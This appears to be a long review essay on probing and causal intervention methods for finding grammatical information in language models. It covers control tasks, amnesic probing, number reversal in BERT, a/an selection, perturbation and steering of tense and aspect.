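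All these probes learn from trees drawn by linguists, so they can find only the kinds of structure those trees contain. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) builds trees without any training. It connects each token to the earlier token with the most similar hidden state, then measures how often a connected group of four tokens is also an unbroken stretch of text. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, such groups become more common up to about the middle layers and then less common. Shuffling the words of the input makes them rarer. The models therefore group neighbouring words, and the grouping depends on natural word order. But this measure counts only groups of adjacent tokens, whereas the structural probe was interesting because it connected words that were not adjacent, such as "keys" and "rusted".

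### Does the probe know the answer already?

A sufficiently powerful probe can learn almost any labelling if it can recognise the words. It could memorise that "cabinet" is a noun without using any information the model computed from context. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task that assigns each word form a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence. "Cabinet" might always be labelled an adverb, for example, so the probe can do well only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

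They applied the method to ELMo, a 2018 model built from recurrent networks, using 45 parts of speech and about 40,000 training sentences. The figures are percentages.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 intermediate units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

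The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. The large MLP memorised nearly everything on the control task, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo represents. Shrinking it to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made memorising much harder. Dropout, a popular method that restrains a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

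The result was starker for syntax, where one task was to find the word that a given word depends on. In the control version, each word form followed an arbitrary rule, such as always attaching to the last word of the sentence. The MLP scored 92.3% on real English syntax and 93.0% on the arbitrary rules.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on it. Differences in accuracy between layers, in ELMo or BERT, may therefore partly reflect how well each layer preserves word identity.

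Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that a probe can be too good. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss on new examples, called its cross-entropy, is never smaller. Subtracting this loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this account choosing a weaker one only makes the estimate worse. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23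 bits, so the hidden states carried at least about 3.38 bits.

They also criticised the control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but a control task always gives it the same label, so a lookup table would solve the task. Knowing a language also involves a good deal of memory, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at memorising.

Instead, they proposed comparing the hidden states with vectors that ignore context, mainly those from fastText, which gives each word form one fixed vector. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states were more informative than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the total uncertainty. For the labels on dependency links, which depend more on context, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most about 12%, the figure for English. An English word's part of speech is usually clear from the word alone, so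 high accuracy on this task is weak evidence that a model has analysed the sentence.

A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same states, they cannot contain less either. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, on the information-theoretic view, a perfect probe would therefore get the same result from every such model. Hidden states are more useful when grammar is easier to extract from them, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease but did not offer one. Their results show why one is needed. For Turkish parts of speech, fastText scored 0.13 bits higher than BERT, which would be impossible with perfect probes because a word's identity can be recovered from its BERT hidden state. With limited training data, fastText's vectors were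 easier for the probes to use.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They rewrote a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + error

where the last term measures how far the probe's answers are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has learned the task well, so the distinction drawn by Hewitt and Liang is valid after all. They also derived that selectivity, if one measures it with losses instead of accuracies, and the gain over a control vector are almost the same quantity when the randomisation is perfect.

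Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments are less convincing than their derivation. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of each criterion correlate just as weakly with each other. That could equally mean that all of these rankings are noisy. The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states, but in Hewitt and Liang's design each label depends on the word, which can be recovered from the hidden states.

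Li and colleagues trained probes on the same random labels twice, once using hidden states from GPT-2 and once using those from a copy with random weights. An MLP probe's accuracy was 69.6% with GPT-2 and 45.7% with the copy, so control accuracy doesn't measure only the probe's ability to memorise. Trained hidden states make words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

They also tried a probe with no separate classifier. It appends the word in question to the sentence and trains a prefix, a series of artificial input vectors, that leads GPT-2 itself to produce the label. This probe identified parts of speech with 94.3% accuracy in the trained model and 13.1% in the random one, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common label. It is an excellent probe by the random-model check, because it learns almost nothing on its own, but the least selective of the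 three they compared by the control task. The two checks measure different things, so the same probe can look good or bad if a study reports only one of them.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Most of this debate concerned ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Li and Subramani applied the method to later models, the newest from 2024, and probed for each word's inflection and its lexeme, or dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Their inflection probes were highly accurate in English and much less accurate on a control task, with selectivity of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages.

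For lexemes, unlike inflection, the linear probe's accuracy declines with depth. In English it starts at 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and falls most steeply in BERT and its relatives. In Turkish it drops from 0.95 to 0.25. The decline makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, since the identity of the current word matters less once the model has used it, while grammatical properties still constrain what can follow. But the lexeme task may simply be harder, because a corpus contains far more lexemes than inflectional categories, and rare lexemes account for most of the errors.

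Selectivity for lexemes is close to zero at every depth. Li and Subramani take this to mean that the early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that the real task resembles the control task. To match "walked" to "walk", a probe mainly has to recognise the form and look up its answer, as it does when the labels are random.

The non-linear probes, with 64 intermediate units, were usually a little more accurate on lexemes but less selective on both tasks. There is little sign of inflectional information that only a non-linear probe could recover, which is consistent with inflection being linearly encoded.

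To see when this information develops, they probed copies of two models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in training. Inflection was already easy to decode in the earliest copies, and its selectivity soon levelled off. Lexeme accuracy tended to fall as training went on. A model seems to form a stable representation of grammatical endings early but keep reorganising what it stores about individual words.

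It is less clear how abstract this treatment is. English inflection is often visible in the spelling, and the probe uses the hidden state at the last token of each word. If a model splits a rare verb into a stem and "ed", the hidden state at "ed" indicates the inflection from the start. The study did not separately examine forms with more than one function, such as "walk" in "to walk" and "they walk". A verb like "put", which looks the same in past and present, would be a stricter test of whether the probe detects tense or only its usual ending.

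### Grammatical or merely probable

Whether a sentence is grammatical is a more abstract property. Language models assign probabilities to sentences, but an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and people may well produce it more often than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Some linguists argue that models have no notion of grammaticality apart from probability.

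In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from damaged copies, using the hidden state at the last token. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and made the damaged copies by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They tested six models with between one and nine billion parameters, the newest being OLMo-3-7B, from 2025.

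The test sentences came from linguists' collections, where the errors are much subtler, such as "The cats licked itself". As a comparison, Wang and colleagues also scored each sentence by the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for Llama-3.1-8B. In rows marked "pairs", the value is the share of minimal pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. In the other rows, it is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5 in every row.

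| Test set | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, English (pairs) | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, English | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, English | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, English | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |
| ScaLA, Swedish | 0.64–0.66 | 0.73–0.75 |
| BLiMP-NL, Dutch (pairs) | 0.84–0.85 | 0.76–0.77 |

On BLiMP, the probe outperforms sentence probability most when the sentences are not paired. Paired sentences have nearly the same words, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects the error. Across unrelated sentences, probability also depends on how common the words and ideas are, which affects the probe less.

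Even so, probability does better than the probe on some phenomena. On pairs that test ellipsis, where a speaker omits words the listener can fill in, probability scored 0.86 in the same model and the probe scored 0.78. Probability also did better on Dutch pairs in all four models that the group tested on other languages.

Two further results suggest that the probe is not just measuring probability. Its scores correlated only moderately with the log-probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.47 in all but one case, where the correlation was lower. When both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, as in "The actor won the battle" beside "The actor won the award", the probe did worse than probability at identifying the plausible one. Though trained only on English, the probe beat or matched probability on most of the Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese tests. Probes trained on other languages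 transferred less well.

The design addresses the worry about memorisation better than a control task could, because a list of words and labels learned from scrambled novels would be no help with Japanese. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the probability score used none. The probe may also have learned something closer to "something is wrong with this word order" than to grammaticality as linguists define it, since a 0.76 chance of ranking two sentences correctly is far from a sharp distinction. At most, the results support the claim that models represent well-formedness partly separately from probability, which is still more than the critics allowed.

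Unlike inflection, this signal is spread widely. Probes worked on the hidden states of most layers, usually best on the middle ones, and even random subsets of the entries worked to some extent. Yet about ten well-chosen entries from across the layers were enough for a usable probe. A small set of entries can therefore be enough for decoding even if the model also keeps the information elsewhere.

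### African languages and the limits of comparison

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven BERT-style models on Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija (Nigerian Pidgin). The results may not apply to current models that generate text. Their probe was an MLP with 50 hidden units, and they added a control task for parts of speech.

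Further training on African languages made grammar easier to read from the hidden states. XLM-R-large, a model trained on 100 languages, reached a selectivity of 38.2 for isiXhosa in its best layer. AfroXLMR-large, a version with further training on 17 African languages, reached 42.5, and Nguni-XLMR-large, which specialises in isiXhosa and its three closest relatives, reached 43.1. Selectivity for Luganda rose from 20.0 to 27.0 in AfroXLMR-large even though the further training did not include Luganda, probably because it included related Bantu languages.

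For most of the languages, selectivity for parts of speech was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell slightly in the last ones. A probe for the topic of a news article did about equally well at every layer. This matches the earlier view of BERT, that word-level grammar is found mainly in certain layers while the meaning of a whole text is spread across them.

Comparing languages is riskier. The best-layer selectivity for isiXhosa was above 30 in every model, while for Igbo it ranged from −0.8 to 7.6. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low figures to how little of the training data comes from Igbo's language family. That may be part of the reason, but the lowest figure came from AfriBERTa, which was trained on Igbo.

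Selectivity also depends on the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can do well on a control task only with words from its training data, because it cannot predict the random label of a new word. isiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so a new text contains many unfamiliar forms. This lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity, whatever the model has learned. Comparisons between models for a single language avoid this problem because the words stay the same.

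### Information that nothing uses

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's vectors for single words through recurrent layers with random weights and probed the output. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's trained first layer, and had a respectable selectivity of 20.6. The random layers had learned nothing, so they could not have been using parts of speech, and were only passing on information already in the word vectors.

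A trained model can pass information along in the same way. What a layer writes to the residual stream normally stays there, so the tense of "drove" may remain readable at layer 20 even if no layer after the tenth uses it. High selectivity would rule out memorisation by the probe, but the model itself might still not use tense at that depth.

Amnesic probing removes a feature from a model's hidden states to test whether the model uses it. If the model relies on the plural feature that a probe detects at "keys", removing that feature should make the model less certain whether to continue with "are" or "is".

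## Removing and swapping grammatical number

Most experiments of this kind have used subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", only "are" is correct, so it is easy to test whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The singular noun "cabinet", next to the verb, could raise the probability of "is". Linguists call such a noun an attractor. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of early work, treats agreement as a standard example of grammar that follows the structure of a sentence rather than the order of its words.

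Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg introduced the test for LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse as the number of attractors grew. According to *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), the network's accuracy fell below chance with four attractors, so the attractors were misleading it and not just making it guess. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues obtained high accuracy from LSTMs in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and used nonsense sentences so that the networks could not rely on meaning.

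### Removal by projection

To remove number from a model's hidden states, researchers first train a linear probe to tell singular from plural. Dividing the probe's weights by their length gives a unit vector v. Projection then subtracts from each hidden state h the part that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Every state now has a projection of zero on v, but a new probe may still find another direction that separates singular from plural. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the modified states, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published this procedure in 2020 as iterative null-space projection.

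The invented states below need two rounds.

| Word | Hidden state | After the first removal | After the second removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | (−7, −1, −1) | (−4, 3, −1) | (−4, 3, 0) |
| keys | (−1, 7, 1) | (−4, 3, 1) | (−4, 3, 0) |
| cabinet | (1, −7, −1) | (4, −3, −1) | (4, −3, 0) |
| cabinets | (7, 1, 1) | (4, −3, 1) | (4, −3, 0) |

Suppose the first probe finds v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of "keys" is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5, so the removal subtracts 5v = (3, 4, 0) and leaves (−4, 3, 1). The third entry still encodes number, and a second probe finds (0, 0, 1). After the second removal, "key" and "keys" are identical but still differ from "cabinet", so the procedure has removed number without removing the word's identity.

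The procedure erases only what a linear probe can find. If singular nouns lay near zero on some direction and plural nouns lay far out on both sides, no single threshold would separate them. The probes would fail and the procedure would stop, but a later layer could still use the information about grammatical number.

### What BERT loses with each property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed six properties from the last layer of BERT, one at a time, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They used a version of BERT whose hidden states have 768 entries. For the results in the table, the model could see the word it had to predict, and it was about 94% accurate before any removal. The last column gives the results of a control that removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

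| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

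A probe can find phrase boundaries quite well, yet the last step of prediction does not depend on them. This suggests that a model may not use information that a probe can detect. Weaker evidence for this is that, across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a property. Six data points are too few to establish that there is no relation, and the accuracies are hard to compare because always guessing the most common label scores 86% for names and only 11% for dependency links.

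The dependency result is weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing as many random directions does almost as much harm. The effect of removing dependency information itself is closer to 5 percentage points than to 87. By the same comparison, removing the 45 parts of speech has an effect of about 44 points, and removing the 12 coarser ones about 28.

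Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model as extra entries in each state and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency links, so removing the dependency links had also removed other information.

When the word was hidden from BERT, removing information about coarse parts of speech mainly reduced accuracy on grammatical words. Accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". The model had lost the information that a grammatical word belonged there, as we would expect if the removed directions carried part of speech.

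Removing information at earlier layers complicates Tenney and colleagues' finding that parts of speech come first in BERT's layers. For unmasked words, removing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. For masked words, it did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although a probe could read part of speech well only near the last layer. The layer where a property is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where the model depends on it. Li and Subramani found a related gap in newer models that compress their middle layers into few dimensions, such as Qwen2.5. Adding an inflection vector in those layers had less effect, even though probes still read inflection accurately there.

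### Separate codes for nouns and verbs

Word prediction draws on many kinds of information, so a drop in its accuracy is hard to interpret. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that a model can solve only if it has information about number. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences, had BERT choose between its singular and plural forms, and removed number information either from the subject noun or from the position of the hidden verb. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for selected layers.

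| Position of the removal | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | 32 | 28 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 29 | 33 |

Up to about layer 6, the model depends on the grammatical number stored at the noun. From layer 10, it depends on the number stored at the verb, and erasing it from the noun no longer makes a difference. Removing equally many random directions instead lowered performance by at most 6 points at the input and at most 1 point at any later layer.

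Directions learned from nouns had no effect at the verb, and vice versa. In the first six layers, the two sets of probe weights pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were nearly perpendicular. English spelling may explain the early opposition, because "-s" marks a plural noun but a singular verb. Lasri and colleagues also note that a form like "hit" is singular as a noun and plural as a verb.

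BERT therefore has no single "plural" direction for both nouns and verbs. One linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted the number of both almost perfectly, which by itself would have suggested a shared direction, but removing the directions it found did little harm at the verb. Number is also not a single direction within one part of speech, at least by this procedure, which removed between 17 and 70 directions for nouns, depending on the layer.

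To find out how grammatical number gets from the noun to the verb, they blocked attention between particular tokens. When the verb's position could not attend to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When no token could attend to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence, and a researcher who intervenes only on the subject and the verb will miss it.

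### Turning a singular subject into a plural one

Erasing number should leave a model guessing, with an accuracy near 50%. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to reverse it instead, which should push accuracy towards zero. They found up to eight perpendicular number directions b₁, b₂, … with the same repeated procedure and changed each hidden state to

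h̃ = h − α[(h · b₁)b₁ + (h · b₂)b₂ + …]

With α = 1, this is ordinary removal. With α = 2, it reverses the sign of the state's component along every number direction. In the invented example, this moves "keys" from (−1, 7, 1) to (−7, −1, −1), which is the state for "key".

Before the intervention, BERT predicted the correct verb form 91.7% of the time. After Hao and Linzen applied the intervention to every token at layer 8, BERT predicted the wrong form 84.6% of the time. Changing only the subject's state at that layer left accuracy at 57.5%, because the effect depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and changing its state in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows the number, and changing the subject's state alone had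 no effect. Changing the states of both words had no effect either, so the number had already spread to other tokens.

Near the top of the network, directions learned from subjects no longer had any effect. Using directions learned at the hidden verb instead lowered accuracy at layer 12 to 7.6%. This agrees with the separate codes that Lasri and colleagues found. The main results also held in 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

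These effects were much larger than those of earlier interventions. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) had looked for the individual neurons that carry agreement. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. They found two distinct mechanisms, depending on the structure of the sentence, and found that sentences with similar structures used similar sets of neurons. According to Hao and Linzen, such interventions changed the model's choices only slightly, so it remained unclear whether a linear code was the main cause of agreement or a minor contributor.

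The main published results, however, use α = 5, which moves a projection of 5 to −20. No singular noun in the toy example lies beyond −5, so the reflected state may be unlike any that a real sentence produces. Hao and Linzen report that α = 2 and α = 3 gave smaller effects of the same kind. They also moved the states of words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same change along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by about 53. The number directions therefore carry little other information that the model needs, at least in sentences built on one template.

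Later work has pursued the same questions in models newer than BERT. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) extends the claim about shared neurons to large models and several kinds of agreement, and researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find whole circuits for number. However, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that intervention studies of shared syntax mostly work at the token level and have left finer components, such as attention heads, largely unexplored.

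### "A" or "an" before the next word exists

The clearest recent demonstration concerns sound rather than number. English uses "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound, whatever the spelling, as in "a university" and "an hour". Linguists call such variants allomorphs. A model that writes from left to right must choose the article before it writes the noun. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with one to three billion parameters make this choice.

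They first trained a linear probe on tokens' input vectors, using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple". They then tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". Across the three models it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly, so it had not just learned to recognise vowel letters. After one round of projection, a new linear probe performed at chance and a non-linear probe did hardly better. A single direction therefore seems to hold this property, whereas Lasri and colleagues removed dozens for number. But a token's input vector is simpler than a hidden state in the middle of a sentence.

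Kim and Lee next tested whether the models use the sound direction, with a version of the "wug test", in which a psychologist asks children for the plural of an invented word. They invented 500 tokens by drawing random vectors that resembled those of real words, so the models could not have memorised whether each one takes "a" or "an". They removed the sound direction from each vector and added back a chosen amount. The models then translated a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", with the invented token as the noun. As the amount rose from the average for consonants to the average for vowels, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an".

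In the last experiment, Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the hidden state just before an article to the state one token later, when the model predicts the noun. In late layers, the map's five best guesses included the actual next word about 90% of the time, far more often than at random positions in the text. The state before the article therefore already encoded a likely noun. Kim and Lee then used the map to translate the sound direction into a direction in the earlier state, and set each state's component along it to the average for the other article. At the best layer, this flipped between 84% and 90% of the articles.

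In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was 86%. It was 75% for the French choice between "le" or "la" and "l'", and 66% for the Italian choice between "un" and "uno". All these rates come from passages where the model's first guess matched both the article and the following word, so they apply to its most predictable choices.

The direction had much less influence when Kim and Lee asked the models outright whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound. It determines which article a model chooses but does not reliably affect its answers about pronunciation. A claim that a model uses this direction is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

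### When removal hurts for the wrong reason

Any change to a hidden state can do damage, so researchers usually compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. This control is fairly weak because a random direction rarely lines up with anything the model uses, whereas a probe's direction may line up with other properties correlated with the category. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role. Removing "subject" could hurt a model because it also removes some information about word order.

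Lasri and colleagues used a better control: they exchanged the noun and verb directions. Both sets came from probes for number, and removing either one did serious harm in the position it came from. If the removal were simply destructive, it should have done harm in the other position too. Reversal experiments give separate evidence against indiscriminate damage. Such damage could reduce accuracy on a two-way choice to 50%, but it is unlikely to make BERT choose the wrong verb 92% of the time, or to let researchers change "a" to "an" and "an" to "a" at will.

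A removal that does no harm is also hard to interpret, because the model may get the information from somewhere else. Changing the subject's state had no effect when "admires" supplied the same information. Later layers can also rebuild removed information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Hao and Linzen acknowledge that their method can show that a model uses a linear code but cannot rule one out.

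Swaps can also mislead more subtly, by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, but a positive value would make a later layer favour "are". The model normally gets the subject's number from another token. A researcher takes the singular state (−1, 0) and replaces its projection onto the direction (0.71, 0.71) with that of the plural state (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second entry is now positive, so the model writes "are". The swap succeeds even though neither entry affects the model's normal choice of verb.

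Methods that search for whichever direction makes a swap succeed are the most prone to this problem. The best known is distributed alignment search, which Boguraev and colleagues used to compare questions and relative clauses. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, cite evidence that it achieves sizeable effects even in networks with random weights, which have learned no grammar. In 2024, Aryaman Arora and colleagues responded to the problem by adding control tasks with arbitrary answers, as Hewitt and Liang had done for probes. After they subtracted the effect on these tasks, distributed alignment search was on average less selective than simpler methods that do not optimise for the effect, such as taking the difference between two averages.

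Researchers who use swapping can avoid the problem in the toy example in two ways. They can swap the whole hidden state, as later studies do with words like "so" and "yet". The result, (1, 0), is a state the model really produces, and the swap correctly has no effect. Or they can choose the direction without looking at the output. The difference between the average plural and the average singular state is (2, 0), which leaves the dormant second entry unchanged. Hao and Linzen took their directions from probes for the subject's number, and Kim and Lee took theirs from probes for the sounds of words, so neither team chose a direction because it changed the verb or the article. That makes a dormant route less likely in their experiments, though an oversized push like α = 5 could still activate one.

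### Tracing a representation by teaching a mistake

Rozner and Shain avoid directions altogether. Their method, perturbation, trains a model for one to five steps on a single wrong example and then looks for other sentences that the mistake has spread to. For instance, they train a model to prefer the invented word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". If the model represents the bird separately from the verb "to duck", the mistake should spread to other sentences about birds and not to people ducking. They measure the spread as

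transfer = log (odds of "glam" against "duck" after training ÷ odds before training)

If the odds in another sentence rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, they have grown a hundredfold and the transfer is about 4.6.

To test morphology, they used the ending "-er", which forms comparatives like "taller" and nouns like "teacher". They taught RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT, to drop the ending from one word and measured the effect on others. The average transfer was 1.73 between words of the same type and 0.003 between words of different types. In a copy with random weights, transfer was about equal within and between the types (0.56 and 0.75) and occurred mainly between words that shared a token. The trained model therefore distinguishes the two endings despite their identical spelling, and the method does not find this distinction in the untrained model.

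Rozner and Shain also returned to the sentences of Boguraev and colleagues. They point out that some of the constructions in that collection share likely next words, which alone could make a swap carry over from one to another. To rule this out, they compared each construction with a nearly identical sentence that lacked it, such as "I know that the man liked him" beside "I know who the man liked", and tested the model on words that had not appeared in the wrong example. In Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, mistakes still spread more among the related constructions than to the comparison sentences. The difference emerged after one to two thousand steps of the model's original training. This supports the earlier conclusion with a method that does not require finding a direction.

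These experiments used agreement only as a comparison, so perturbation has not yet tested grammatical number itself. Perturbation also does not rely on directions, which limits what it can explain. The training step may change any weight in the model, so the result shows that two uses of a word or construction share something, but does not locate what they share or provide a way to control it.

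## Steering tense and aspect

If a direction represents past tense, adding it to the hidden states while a model generates text should put the verbs into the past tense and change nothing else. Klerings and colleagues tested this for English tense and aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Tense places an event before, at or after the moment of speaking. Aspect concerns how the event unfolds. The progressive presents it as under way, the perfect presents it as seen from a later point, the perfect progressive combines the two, and the simple aspect does neither. Three tenses and four aspects give twelve forms.

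| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | drove | drives | will drive |
| Progressive | was driving | is driving | will be driving |
| Perfect | had driven | has driven | will have driven |
| Perfect progressive | had been driving | has been driving | will have been driving |

The study covered only English because few languages have such a regular grid of tense and aspect. Most of the forms take more than one word, so a model has to get three words right in a row to write "had been driving".

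### Estimating the directions

Klerings and colleagues started with 692 sentences from an annotated corpus, each containing a single verb. Some forms were very rare, so they used GPT-4o to generate more examples, bringing the total to 1,543. They tested on 281 sentences from another collection. They represented each sentence as one vector, the sum of its tokens' hidden states divided by the square root of the number of tokens.

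Linear probes identified tense and aspect almost perfectly in both models, with F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, it was 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

The steering directions did not come from these probes. For each value, such as past, the study took the mean m of the past-tense sentence vectors and their covariance matrix C, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The direction is

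v = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when C does not have one. Multiplying by C⁺ gives less weight to entries that differ a lot from one past-tense sentence to the next. Suppose the vectors had two unrelated entries, both with mean 3, but with variances of 9 and 1. Then C⁺m is (0.33, 3) and v is about (0.11, 0.99), so the direction relies almost entirely on the entry that past-tense sentences agree on. The formula follows the theory of categories with several values, and it handles each value separately, so nothing in it forces past, present and future apart.

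To compare tense with aspect, the study subtracted the past direction from the future one, and the perfect from the progressive. In Llama, the cosine between the two differences was 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular. Averaged over all such contrasts at the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models represent tense and aspect largely independently. The numbers fit that conclusion, but two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Llama's would also have a cosine of about 0.02. The result is informative mainly because words like "had" mark both tense and aspect, which could easily have made the directions more similar.

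### Three steering formulas

At every step of generation, the study changed the hidden state h of the latest token at one layer. With t for the target direction, s for the direction of the value the sentence would otherwise have, and α for the strength, the three versions are

1. addition: h′ = h + αt
2. addition and subtraction: h′ = h + αt − αs
3. addition and projection: h′ = h + αt − (h · s)s

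Suppose the present direction is (1, 0), the past direction is (0, 1), the hidden state is (4, 1) and α = 6. Addition adds α times the past direction and gives (4, 7), which is strongly past but still as present as before. Subtraction also subtracts α times the present direction and gives (−2, 7), which overshoots because the hidden state's present component was only 4. Projection instead removes exactly that component and gives (0, 7).

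The models performed three tasks. In the first, they wrote a sentence in response to one of 83 prompts, such as "Generate a single sentence:". In the second, they repeated a sentence after seeing two examples of repetition. In the third, they converted a sentence to another tense or aspect, again after two examples. Steering has to override the examples in the last two tasks. For instance, a model that has seen examples of repetition is likely to copy "I jumped into the lake" with "jumped" unchanged.

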